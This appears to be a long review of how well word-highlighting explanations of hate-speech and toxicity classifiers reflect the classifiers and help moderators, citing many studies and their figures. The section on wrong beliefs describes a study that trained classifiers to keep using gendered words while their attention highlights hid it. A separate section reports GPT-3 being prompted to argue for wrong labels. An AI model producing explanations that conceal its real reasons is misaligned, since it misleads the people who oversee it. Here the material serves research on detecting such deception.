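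| Training data and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Neutral or positive sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta's tweets, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta's tweets, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson's tweets, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson's tweets, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen's Reddit comments, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
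| Vidgen's Reddit comments, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The second and fourth classifiers have nearly the same SHAP score, but one flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences and the other 22 per cent. Sufficiency distinguishes the two. LIME did worse than SHAP. It gave "Muslims" an average score just below zero for the third classifier, even though that classifier flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences.

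Low necessity should be a sign of the opposite fault, where a classifier reacts to hostile words whoever the target is. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups. It flagged 72 per cent of sentences abusing an individual, which is a mistake only under a rule limited to protected groups, and 37 per cent of those abusing an object, such as a vegetable. But three of the other classifiers all had a necessity of 0.82 for "women", and they flagged 15, 28 and 61 per cent of the sentences abusing an individual. Necessity is therefore a rougher guide to this fault than sufficiency is to the other.

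A highlight with one number per word can't show both whether a word is necessary for the label and whether it is sufficient. In "I hate women", colouring "women" strongly could mean that the classifier correctly requires a target, or that it flags any mention of women. If a tweet contains two insults, each may be sufficient and neither necessary. Selection shares can't distinguish these cases. A word's share can even be zero when the word is sufficient for the label, as with the second insult in the toy classifier.

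### The cause of a label and the reason a text breaks a rule

A word can cause the classifier's label without being a reason the text breaks a rule, because whether a text breaks a rule depends on the rule and on what the text means, not on the classifier. For example, erasing "woman" from "You are a smart woman" lowers the label's probability by 0.48, so the word is a cause of the label, but the text doesn't break a rule against misogyny.

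The difference is harder to notice when the label is right. One of Balkır and colleagues' classifiers correctly flagged both "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much". In the first sentence, "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and "disgust" 0.96, so the label depended on both the target and the hostility. In the second, "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.20, while "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1, so the classifier would probably have flagged the sentence even with a less hostile verb.

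A moderator applying a rule against contempt for religious groups would point to "disgust" and "Muslims" together. Highlighting both words would look right but would wrongly suggest that the classifier had detected contempt. A faithful highlight would mainly colour "Muslims", which would look like a poor reason for removing the post. That would help an engineer but might confuse the post's author. The same applies to Wang's 2018 masking example, where the classifier responded to "those god damn" and hardly at all to the slur.

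Masking only changes the classifier's input, so it can't identify why a text breaks a rule unless someone also applies the rule to the altered text. "I hate oranges" no longer breaks a rule against hate speech, so the target was part of the reason. "These Muslims delight me so much" doesn't break it either, so the hostile verb was also part of the reason, even if the classifier made little use of it.

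### Can highlights reveal reliance on identity terms?

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested thousands of texts rather than individual examples. They mainly measured how far the probability of the predicted label changes when an identity term is swapped, such as when the term for Black people is replaced with the one for white people. They did the same for gender and religion. The altered texts are usually as natural as the originals, so swapping avoids much of the objection to erasing words.

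They then tested whether the words with high scores are also the ones that change the output when replaced. The table gives the average correlation between score and change in output for terms about race in a large collection of online comments. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. BERT had additional training for the task, while Qwen3-4B only followed a prompt.

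| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Masking | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Masking and the L2 gradient were among the better methods on both models, and SHAP was poor on both, despite the earlier recommendation for misogyny detection. Wang and colleagues describe the best methods as effective, which seems fair for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, however, even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect of swapping terms, so a moderator should not rely heavily on the score for one comment.

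The scores are more useful for sorting many comments. Wang and colleagues divided 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions into halves by the L2 gradient of the identity term. Swapping terms changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the higher half and 0.09 in the lower half. Asking the model whether stereotypes had influenced its answers was much less informative. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and swapping terms had less effect on those answers than on the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same year, was a better judge but still did worse than the gradient. Newer models may do better.

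A method's success at erasure tests did not predict its success at finding bias. On BERT, DecompX found the words whose masking lowered the probability most, but its correlation with the effect of swapping identity terms was only 0.40. Attention did much worse on the erasure test, yet its correlation was 0.62. The erasure test masks words of any kind, whereas the bias test only replaces identity terms with those of another group. So even if selection shares passed the erasure test proposed for DeepHate, they would need a separate test before anyone used them to look for bias against a group.

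The highlights also did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. Swapping the identity terms in a sample of texts was a better guide and often required fewer resources. Wang and colleagues also trained BERT to give these terms lower scores, which reduced several measures of bias. Afterwards, attention was much less informative about the remaining bias, particularly if the training had used attention, but masking and the L2 gradient still worked. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence of fairness if developers have trained the model to produce them.

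The problem also occurs outside research models. *Lost in Moderation* reports that "gay" and "jews" pushed OpenAI's moderation tool toward flagging harmless texts, while words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts get through. These findings rely on SHAP, which did poorly in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so it would be worth checking them by swapping the terms directly.

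## Comparisons with words marked by people

Erasing or swapping words tests a highlight against the classifier's behaviour, but many researchers test it against people's judgement instead. They ask people to mark the words that justify a label (a rationale), or to judge whether a highlighted phrase justifies it. A high score on either test is evidence of plausibility, meaning that the highlight seems reasonable to people.

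### Scoring a highlight

Suppose a comment reads "shut up you lying useless clown and go home", and people mark "lying", "useless" and "clown". If a highlight covers "you", "lying", "clown" and "home", it matches the people's marks on two words, "lying" and "clown".

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Shared words by coloured words | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Shared words by marked words | 2/3 = 0.67 |
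| Token F1 | 2 × precision × recall by precision + recall | 0.57 |
| Overlap (IOU, intersection over union) | Shared words by words in either set | 2/5 = 0.40 |

A stricter score, IOU F1, counts a highlight as a match only if the overlap is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from the matches. This highlight is not a match, and it still wouldn't be without "home", because the overlap would be exactly 0.5. IOU F1 is therefore often much lower than token F1.

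Selection shares are numbers, so scoring them this way requires a rule such as "colour the top five words". The score also depends on what proportion of the words people mark. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, collected rationales for Telugu, Hindi and English comments. The Telugu comments average 6.5 words and their rationales 3.1, so colouring every word would give a token F1 of about 0.65. The Hindi comments average 18.8 words and their rationales 3.3, so doing the same would give only about 0.30. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be poor for the Telugu comments but good for the Hindi ones.

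### A weighted selection count judged by a physician

The closest published test of selection counting comes from medicine. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained classifiers to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. One was a convolutional network with max pooling and a linear final layer. They scored each phrase as follows:

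score of phrase i for code c = sum of W_cj over the filters j that selected phrase i

W_cj is the weight that the final layer gives filter j for code c. Setting every weight to 1 would turn the score into an ordinary selection count, and multiplying each weight by the filter's winning value would turn it into the exact contribution. For the toy classifier that labels "you are a clown", the three scores are:

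| Token | Selection count | Weighted count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | 3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| are | 2 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clown | 1 | 3 | 2.70 |

The weights make the score specific to a class and give it a sign, which moves "clown" into first place. The score still does not include the size of the winning value, so "clown" would keep its score of 3 even if its value fell far enough to change the label.

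A physician judged snippets for 100 randomly chosen predicted codes, without knowing which method had produced each snippet. Each snippet was a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| How the phrase was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
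| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression weights | 41 | 18 |
| Max pooling with the weighted count | 36 | 13 |

Max pooling came last in both columns, but this is weak evidence against the weighted count. Only one physician rated the snippets, and a gap of 10 in 100 between attention and max pooling is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the ratings as independent. Mullenbach and colleagues also don't say whether the first column includes the second, so the physician may have approved as few as 36 or as many as 49 of the max-pooling snippets.

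The methods also explained different models. The attention model had an F1 of 0.54 at predicting codes and the max-pooling model 0.42, so some of the poor snippets may reflect a poorer classifier. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression had an F1 of only 0.27 and its snippets did better than the max-pooling model's. Nobody rated an unweighted count, so we can't tell how much the weights helped. Discharge summaries are also very different from tweets. They run to about 1,500 words but usually state the diagnosis somewhere, whereas abuse often depends on implication.

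The method with the most informative snippets searched the summary for the phrase most similar to the code's official description, without using a classifier. The comparison favoured this method because the researchers left out cases where it found no similar phrase, about 12 per cent of the test set. Its snippets can't show how any model reached its prediction, yet the physician found them about as good as those from attention.

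### Marked words in abuse data

The nearest equivalent for tweets is *Task-specific Word Identification from Short Texts Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, by Yuan, Wu and Xiang. They collected tweets with the hashtags "#sexism" or "#racism" and had two experts mark the words related to discrimination in 300 of them. Their max-pooled network reads one word at a time. A word's score is the sum of weight times value over all the filters, so unlike a selection count, it includes filters that selected a different word.

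In 99 per cent of the tweets, the top-scoring word was one the experts had marked, and the top three words had an F1 of 0.73. These results are probably inflated, because the researchers removed the hash signs but left in the words "sexism" and "racism", which determined the labels. Many of the tweets also complain about discrimination instead of expressing it. More usefully, a gradient method applied to a max-pooled network of the same design ranked a marked word first in only 51 per cent of tweets. The choice of scoring method can therefore matter a great deal even when the type of classifier stays the same.

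*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset that most later work uses. It has 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post. Posts average 23 words, so selecting five at random would give a token F1 of roughly 0.2.

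One of Mathew and colleagues' classifiers max pools the hidden states of a recurrent network, much as DeepHate does. With the words chosen by LIME, it had a token F1 of 0.385 and an IOU F1 of 0.167. BERT with LIME had a higher token F1, 0.468, but a lower IOU F1, 0.118. Mathew and colleagues didn't score selection counts, but they released the data and code, so someone else could do it with little effort.

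*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest comparison, a competition that used 10,629 comments people had already rated toxic. Up to seven raters marked the toxic parts of each comment, and the organisers kept the characters that a majority had marked. They scored submissions by character-level F1, as a percentage.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best submission, trained on marked comments | 70.8 |
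| Word list built from marked comments | 65.0 |
| SHAP on BERT | 59.9 |
| LIME on two simple linear classifiers | 58.9 and 59.2 |
| Attention in an LSTM, two teams | 49.7 and 50.1 |
| Masking words in an LSTM | 38.3 |
| Random characters | 12.2 |

The classifiers behind SHAP, LIME, attention and masking were trained only on labels for whole comments, so lower agreement with people was to be expected. Masking agreed least, even though it measures most directly how a word affects the output. The team that tried masking got an F1 of 50.1 from attention. Either the LSTM relied on words that people don't consider toxic, or the team chose a poor cut-off for turning the scores into marks, and the F1 doesn't show which.

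Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models*, designed highlights for moderators at a Slovak news discussion platform. They had more than 20 million comments and records of which ones moderators had removed. The highlights come from a two-network model that labels each comment using only the words it has selected. Training penalises long or scattered selections, so the model tends to mark short phrases, which average 2.5 words compared with 1.5 for a gradient method.

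The researchers marked the inappropriate words in 100 comments themselves. When their best models selected 10 to 15 per cent of the words, nearly 90 per cent of the selected words were ones they had marked. They set recall aside because one bad phrase is usually enough for a moderator to block a comment. That is reasonable for removals, but a moderator who is about to approve a comment also needs to know whether the model missed any inappropriate words.

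In this system, a separate classifier that reads the whole comment decides which comments moderators see, while the highlighted words come from the other two networks. Those networks learned from the same data, but they could rely on different words from the classifier that flagged the comment, and 90 per cent precision wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

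Highlighting words from a dictionary of insults can closely match the words people marked, even though the dictionary contains no information about the classifier. The dictionary's score therefore shows how closely a highlight can match human markings without being faithful to the classifier.

Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, 2023) compared dictionaries with other methods on HateXplain and the competition data. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other, using only toxic posts. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of method, as a percentage.

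| Method | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on the competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made list of abusive words | 47.4 | 46.1 |
| Explanation of a BERT toxicity classifier | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| BERT trained to mark words | 42.8 | 27.5 |

The ready-made word lists scored higher than the explanations in both comparisons. When training and test posts came from the same dataset, the best explanations scored higher than the lists, with F1 scores of 54.0 and 57.6. Explanations of a classifier can therefore agree with people better than a word list does, but an F1 of 45 alone does not show that the highlighted words reveal anything about the classifier.

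Training a model to agree with people is another way to separate the two properties. Mathew and colleagues trained the attention weights of a recurrent network to match the words people had marked, which raised token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the label's probability when the top five words are removed, barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281. The attention weights matched human reasons much more closely, but removing the top five words affected the prediction about as much as before.

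Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, found something similar with BERT. Two ways of training its attention on the HateXplain rationales gave token F1 scores of 0.411 and 0.681, and comprehensiveness of 0.424 and 0.406. The second method did better on another erasure test, which keeps only the highlighted words. The label's probability fell by 0.160 with the first method and rose by 0.033 with the second. Better agreement may therefore come with some gain in faithfulness, but one has to run the erasure tests to find out.

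The gap is harder to check with large language models. Rehman and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model to list the hateful words in a comment. They could score these lists only for agreement with people, because an erasure test compares probabilities and the prompted models gave none. One Hindi example compares a group of people to barking dogs. In earlier tests, language models picked out "dogs" but missed the words for barking and for taking offence, which the annotator had marked. Newer models may well do better, but closer agreement with the annotator would still be evidence only of plausibility.

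Their own system adds words chosen by Llama 3.1 to those that its explanation method finds for a smaller classifier, which assigns the label. The words from Llama may make the highlight more convincing, but they can't explain the label because they come from a different model.

### Abuse with no word to mark

All these scores assume that the abuse lies in particular words. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that toxicity sometimes comes from whole expressions whose words may be harmless individually. "People like you should never have been let into this country" contains no insulting word to mark. Marking the whole sentence would be accurate but give a moderator no useful information, and marking "people" or "country" would be misleading.

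In the competition's test set, 19.7 per cent of the toxic comments had no marked words. A system got full credit for such a comment if it marked nothing and no credit if it marked anything. A method that always marks something could therefore score at most 80.3 per cent, even if it was perfect on the other comments. Selection shares have this problem because some word always ranks highest. A fixed cut-off could leave a comment unmarked, but the lack of marks wouldn't be a sign of implicit abuse.

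But the 19.7 per cent is a poor estimate of how common implicit abuse is, because comments could end up with no marked words for other reasons. Raters were told to mark nothing if they thought the comment wasn't toxic, or if they thought all of it was. If they chose different words, there might be no majority for any of them. "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no marked words in the final data, although most readers could easily find some to mark.

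Methods that look for obvious insults have an advantage on the comments that do have marks. Most of the marked passages in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. This helps explain why a simple word list came within 6 points of the winner. A highlighting method could therefore do well in the competition and still fail on the comments where a moderator most needs help.

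### How far people agree with each other

Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.61 on 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 in larger samples. On a similar scale, Muscato and colleagues report 0.49 for the HateXplain rationales and 0.62 for a Portuguese dataset marked by two experts. The average overlap between two people's marks was apparently 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on the Portuguese data. For a single post, an overlap of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52, so a highlight with an F1 of 0.5 may match one annotator's marks about as well as another annotator's would.

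Some of this disagreement is about what makes the text abusive. One HateXplain post attacks supporters of immigration and calls them idiots. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words about immigration, Islam and politics. The third also marked "idiot" and labelled the post merely offensive. Each set of marks fits its label, and a single highlight can't match both.

Researchers usually merge different people's marks before scoring, and their choice of rule can change the score. Suppose one person marks only "clown" in the invented comment, another marks "lying useless clown", and a third marks "shut up" and "clown". A majority rule keeps just "clown", so a highlight of that one word has an F1 of 1. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) instead keeps every word that anyone marked. The rationale then has five words, and the same highlight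 has an F1 of 0.33.

The labels that the marked words are supposed to justify are also uncertain. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They reviewed only the disagreements, so their count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Still, words marked to justify a wrong label are a poor standard for judging the words an explanation highlights.

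More training for annotators can reduce disagreement. Rehman and colleagues found agreement of 61 to 80 per cent at first, held further guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the comments again. Kappa then reached 0.81 to 0.85, depending on the language. Consistent marks make small differences between methods easier to measure. But the annotators may have learned to apply the same guidelines without agreeing on why a comment is hateful, and moderators or users who did not attend the sessions might still mark different words.

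## Experiments with lay readers

Even a highlight that matches the words people would mark may not help readers decide whether a comment is abusive. To test this, researchers have to show highlights to some readers and not to others, then compare their decisions. Most of the experiments below recruited online workers with no training in moderation. None used selection shares, so the results apply to selection shares only if readers respond to coloured words in much the same way whatever method produced the colours.

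A highlight can mislead readers by making a wrong label look right or by drawing attention away from uncoloured words that matter. Even when the label is correct, the highlight can give readers a wrong idea of how the classifier works. An experiment on one of these problems may reveal little about the others.

### Judging toxic comments with highlights

The most direct test is *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020). The study recruited 480 online workers and showed each of them 48 of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Workers predicted how many other people would call each comment toxic, rather than giving their own opinion. They chose between less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. Because toxicity is subjective, the study based the correct answers on ratings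 that 54 other workers had already given each comment. Workers earned five cents for each correct prediction.

The highlights came from a model that first chooses words and then scores the comment from those words alone. The chosen words appeared in a single shade of red. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted little or nothing. The instructions warned workers that the model was "not entirely reliable".

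That was an understatement, because Carton and colleagues deliberately over-represented the model's errors. The model puts 86 per cent of comments in the full collection into the right quarter, but it was right about only 37.5 per cent of the 96. They argue that highlights are useful only if people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct predictions. If the model were nearly always right, people could improve just by agreeing with it.

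| What workers saw | Correct | Too low | Too high | Same answer as the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | .544 | .276 | .179 | .432 | 10.16 |
| Highlights | .514 | .353 | .133 | .436 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | .525 | .315 | .160 | .535 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | .524 | .337 | .139 | .533 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | .526 | .357 | .116 | .519 | 10.65 |
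| Prediction and keyword highlights | .518 | .346 | .135 | .531 | 9.88 |
| (Model alone) | .375 | .396 | .229 | | |

Carton and colleagues call the "too low" and "too high" columns false negative and false positive rates. But in every row, these two figures and the accuracy add up to 1, apart from rounding, so they appear to be shares of all answers, not the share of toxic comments that workers missed and the share of harmless ones they wrongly flagged. An answer of "a half to three quarters" for a comment that 80 per cent of raters called toxic would count as a false negative, although a moderator probably wouldn't consider that a miss.

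Highlights did not significantly change accuracy, with or without a prediction, but without one they changed the kind of error readers made. Missed toxicity (answers that were too low) rose from .276 to .353, while false alarms fell from .179 to .133. The resulting 3-point drop in accuracy was not significant, but the researchers had planned the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change, so it could easily have missed a real loss of 3.

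Seeing the prediction made workers agree with the model more often, which helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. Adding highlights barely changed overall agreement, which is evidence against the worry that highlights make people trust any label more. But workers with highlights tended to accept the model's "toxic" labels less often and its "non-toxic" labels more often. They were more willing to question a highlighted phrase than a comment with nothing highlighted.

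Carton and colleagues suggest that readers concentrate on the highlighted text and neglect the rest, which may also be toxic. That would explain the low answers, but they did not measure where workers looked. Workers could instead have trusted the model's judgement too much. The model predicted that about half the comments were non-toxic, and a worker could have read every word of those and taken the lack of red highlighting as reassurance.

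Partial highlights marked only the most toxic passage of a comment, so if people neglect uncoloured text, these highlights should produce more answers that are too low. They did, but the difference was small (.357 against .337) and could be due to chance. Recording eye movements, or reporting the errors separately for comments with and without highlights, would be a better test.

Selection shares might have the opposite effect on readers. Even a harmless comment would almost always contain a coloured word, which a reader might take as a sign of abuse, so false alarms could go up. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that selection shares would lead to the same errors Carton and colleagues found.

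The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. A prediction on its own slowed workers down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Adding highlights to the prediction cut the time per comment from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds, or about 16 per cent. The highlights may have made it easier to judge whether the model was right, or workers may just have read less carefully. Carton and colleagues suggest that showing no explanation may sometimes be better when time is not a concern.

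Keyword highlights did about as well as the model's own highlights. They came from a separate linear classifier that treats a word the same way in every context, and they didn't necessarily fit the prediction beside them. Workers were just as fast with them, so the time saving apparently doesn't require faithful highlights. However, the comparison isn't strong, because about half the comments had little or nothing highlighted under any of the methods.

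The lack of any gain in accuracy may also reflect the task. As Carton and colleagues point out, the hard part may have been predicting how many people would object to a phrase, not finding the phrase. A highlight can't help much with that. They list other limits too:

- The highlights had no shades and did not mark words that counted against toxicity.
- Workers saw the comment, prediction and highlights all at once, with no chance to form their own view first.
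- The sample was far more toxic than ordinary comments and the model far less accurate, which probably made workers more sceptical.
- The workers were not moderators applying a platform's rules, and they saw the comments outside the conversation.

### Explanations in sentences

Highlights are least useful when the abuse is only implied. For these cases, *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tried explanations written as sentences. One example post tells a woman to get "one of the boys" to carry something too heavy for her. Its explanation is that the post targets women and implies they are physically weak.

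In one experiment, 454 online workers acted as moderators and chose one of four actions for each of 30 posts, from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | All posts | Hard toxic | Hard harmless | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 |
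| Target group only | 61.7 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 |
| Written by experts | 66.5 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 |

Expert explanations, written by two of the researchers, raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 on the hard harmless ones. Explanations from GPT-3.5 raised it by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the hard harmless ones, so they made no difference overall. Readers took a median of 10.6 seconds per post without an explanation and about 4 seconds longer with any kind, even one or two words naming a group.

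Much of the gap between the two kinds of sentence came from mistakes by GPT-3.5, which judged only 60 per cent of the hard toxic posts correctly. One post joked that a dating website and a family history website are the same site in Alabama, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites, and 39.8 per cent of the workers who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who saw no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged 80 per cent of the hard toxic posts correctly. Today's models would probably do better still, so the GPT-3.5 results are a poor guide to how well machine-written explanations work now.

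The expert results also need some caution. Those explanations were always right, and they more or less revealed the answer, since the explanation of a harmless post named no target. No group saw only the correct verdict, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helped or workers just followed good advice. The experiment also doesn't show that sentences work better than the highlights Carton and colleagues tested, because no group saw highlights and the posts and task were different.

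About 77 per cent of workers given GPT-3.5's explanations and 78 per cent of those given the experts' explanations agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Only the experts' explanations improved workers' decisions overall, so workers' impressions were not a reliable guide to whether the explanations helped them decide.

### Persuading people of the wrong label

A fluent explanation can change people's minds even when it was written to defend the wrong answer. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3 argue that each of 100 tweets from HateXplain was hateful, then that it was not. The 2,400 participants rated hatefulness from 1 to 5 with no explanation, one explanation or both. The average ratings for GPT-3's shorter explanations were as follows.

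| HateXplain label | No explanation | Argues "hateful" | Argues "not hateful" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

An argument for the wrong label moved the average by 0.48 points for the non-hateful tweets and 0.39 for the hateful ones. Showing both arguments barely changed the averages. The experiment measures false confidence in a label fairly directly, but the explanations don't describe how any classifier reached its decision, because GPT-3 was following an instruction to defend one side.

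Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who saw none. Two such small panels would often disagree about borderline tweets anyway, and the study had no second panel without explanations to measure how often. When people saw both short arguments, many labels changed even though the averages hardly moved. Part of the 20 per cent is therefore probably ordinary disagreement, and the shifts in the averages are better evidence of persuasion.

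Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides led to fewer changed labels, but the pairs of arguments averaged 173 words. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with these pairs, 69 did not scroll down to read all the text. A platform that relied on balanced explanations would need to keep them short enough for people to finish.

A more recent experiment found a similar advantage in showing more than one side. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people who report illegal content have to explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to go through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and choose the legal provision that applied. Some got a single suggestion with a short rationale from an AI assistant, others could read arguments for and against several provisions,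 and the rest had no help. In both assisted groups, the advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the advice was wrong, people who had seen arguments for and against chose the right provision more often than people who had seen a single suggestion, and their mistakes were legally closer to the correct answer. A single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse. Sekwenz and colleagues did not test word highlights, but a highlight that colours only the evidence for abuse resembles the single suggestion more than the balanced arguments. A second colour could mark words that count against the label, but selection shares have no sign, so they could not identify those words.

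### Misreading the colours

The experiments so far tested whether explanations change people's decisions, but readers first have to understand what the colours mean. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences with colours assigned at random. Workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If they read only the colour, nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

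Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and fell with the length of the sentence. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that workers confused how much a word influenced the model with how much it would have influenced them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop should be important.

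Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again with German sentences and with scores from integrated gradients instead of random colours. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, replicated it with 100 workers and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the colour of a neighbouring word changes how important a word seems. With random colours, a strongly coloured word raised the importance rating of the word to its right if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". Unrelated neighbours tended to have the opposite effect. With SHAP scores, the direction of these effects differed, so there is no simple correction.

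These biases would distort how people read the highlighting on a hateful tweet even if the scores were perfectly faithful. A reader would tend to give a slur more weight than its colour indicates and "but" less, because "but" is short and sounds harmless. The reader could then miss that the classifier relies oddly on a word like "but", which an engineer would want to know. Selection shares would add to the effect of sentence length, because they already tend to give words in long tweets paler colours.

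Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bar charts removed the influence of word length, and adjusting the colours to allow for predicted misreadings reduced how much ratings drifted during the experiment. Facebook's tool for plotting selection counts already uses bars, so in this respect it is better than a coloured tweet. But all these experiments measured how important people thought a word was. Nobody made a decision about a comment, so the results don't show how often a misread colour would lead to a wrong removal.

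### Wrong beliefs about how a classifier works

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made misleading highlights on purpose. They trained LSTM classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, so words such as "Ms." and "he" helped. During training, they added a penalty for attention on those words:

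penalty = −λ × log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention on the gendered words and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention falls on those words and 0.01 when 1 per cent does. Training reduced that attention from about 50 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 96 per cent. A classifier that never saw the gendered words reached only 93 per cent, so the altered classifier must still have been using them.

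Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each version and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66 per cent of predictions with the original highlights and for none with the altered ones. Yet they rated the altered highlights almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The experiment measures wrong beliefs about the model's reasons rather than about the label, since a model can give a biography the right label for a bad reason. Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but enough to show that it can happen.

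The deception works because an LSTM passes information between neighbouring words before the model computes attention. In a related test, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gendered pronouns to zero after training, and the classifier still identified a person's gender more than 99 per cent of the time. A developer could lower the selection share of "woman" without even retraining the model, by adding zero-weight coordinates that select other words, as in the toy classifier.

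Highlights can leave people with a poor understanding of a model even when no one intends to deceive them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested that understanding with 173 people and two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only slightly better than chance at this task, so participants could not just assume that the model reasoned as they did. They guessed the model's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing the experience it described. They saw explanations while practising, but not in the test.

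| Model | Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Coefficients of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same, with lists of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

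None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the label, even for the linear model. The coefficients did seem to help them edit. Arora and colleagues describe the linear model's gain of 3 points as significant, but the 95 per cent interval in their table just includes zero. The evidence is much stronger for the last row, where people also saw the 20 words most associated with each label, taken from a linear model trained to copy BERT's answers.

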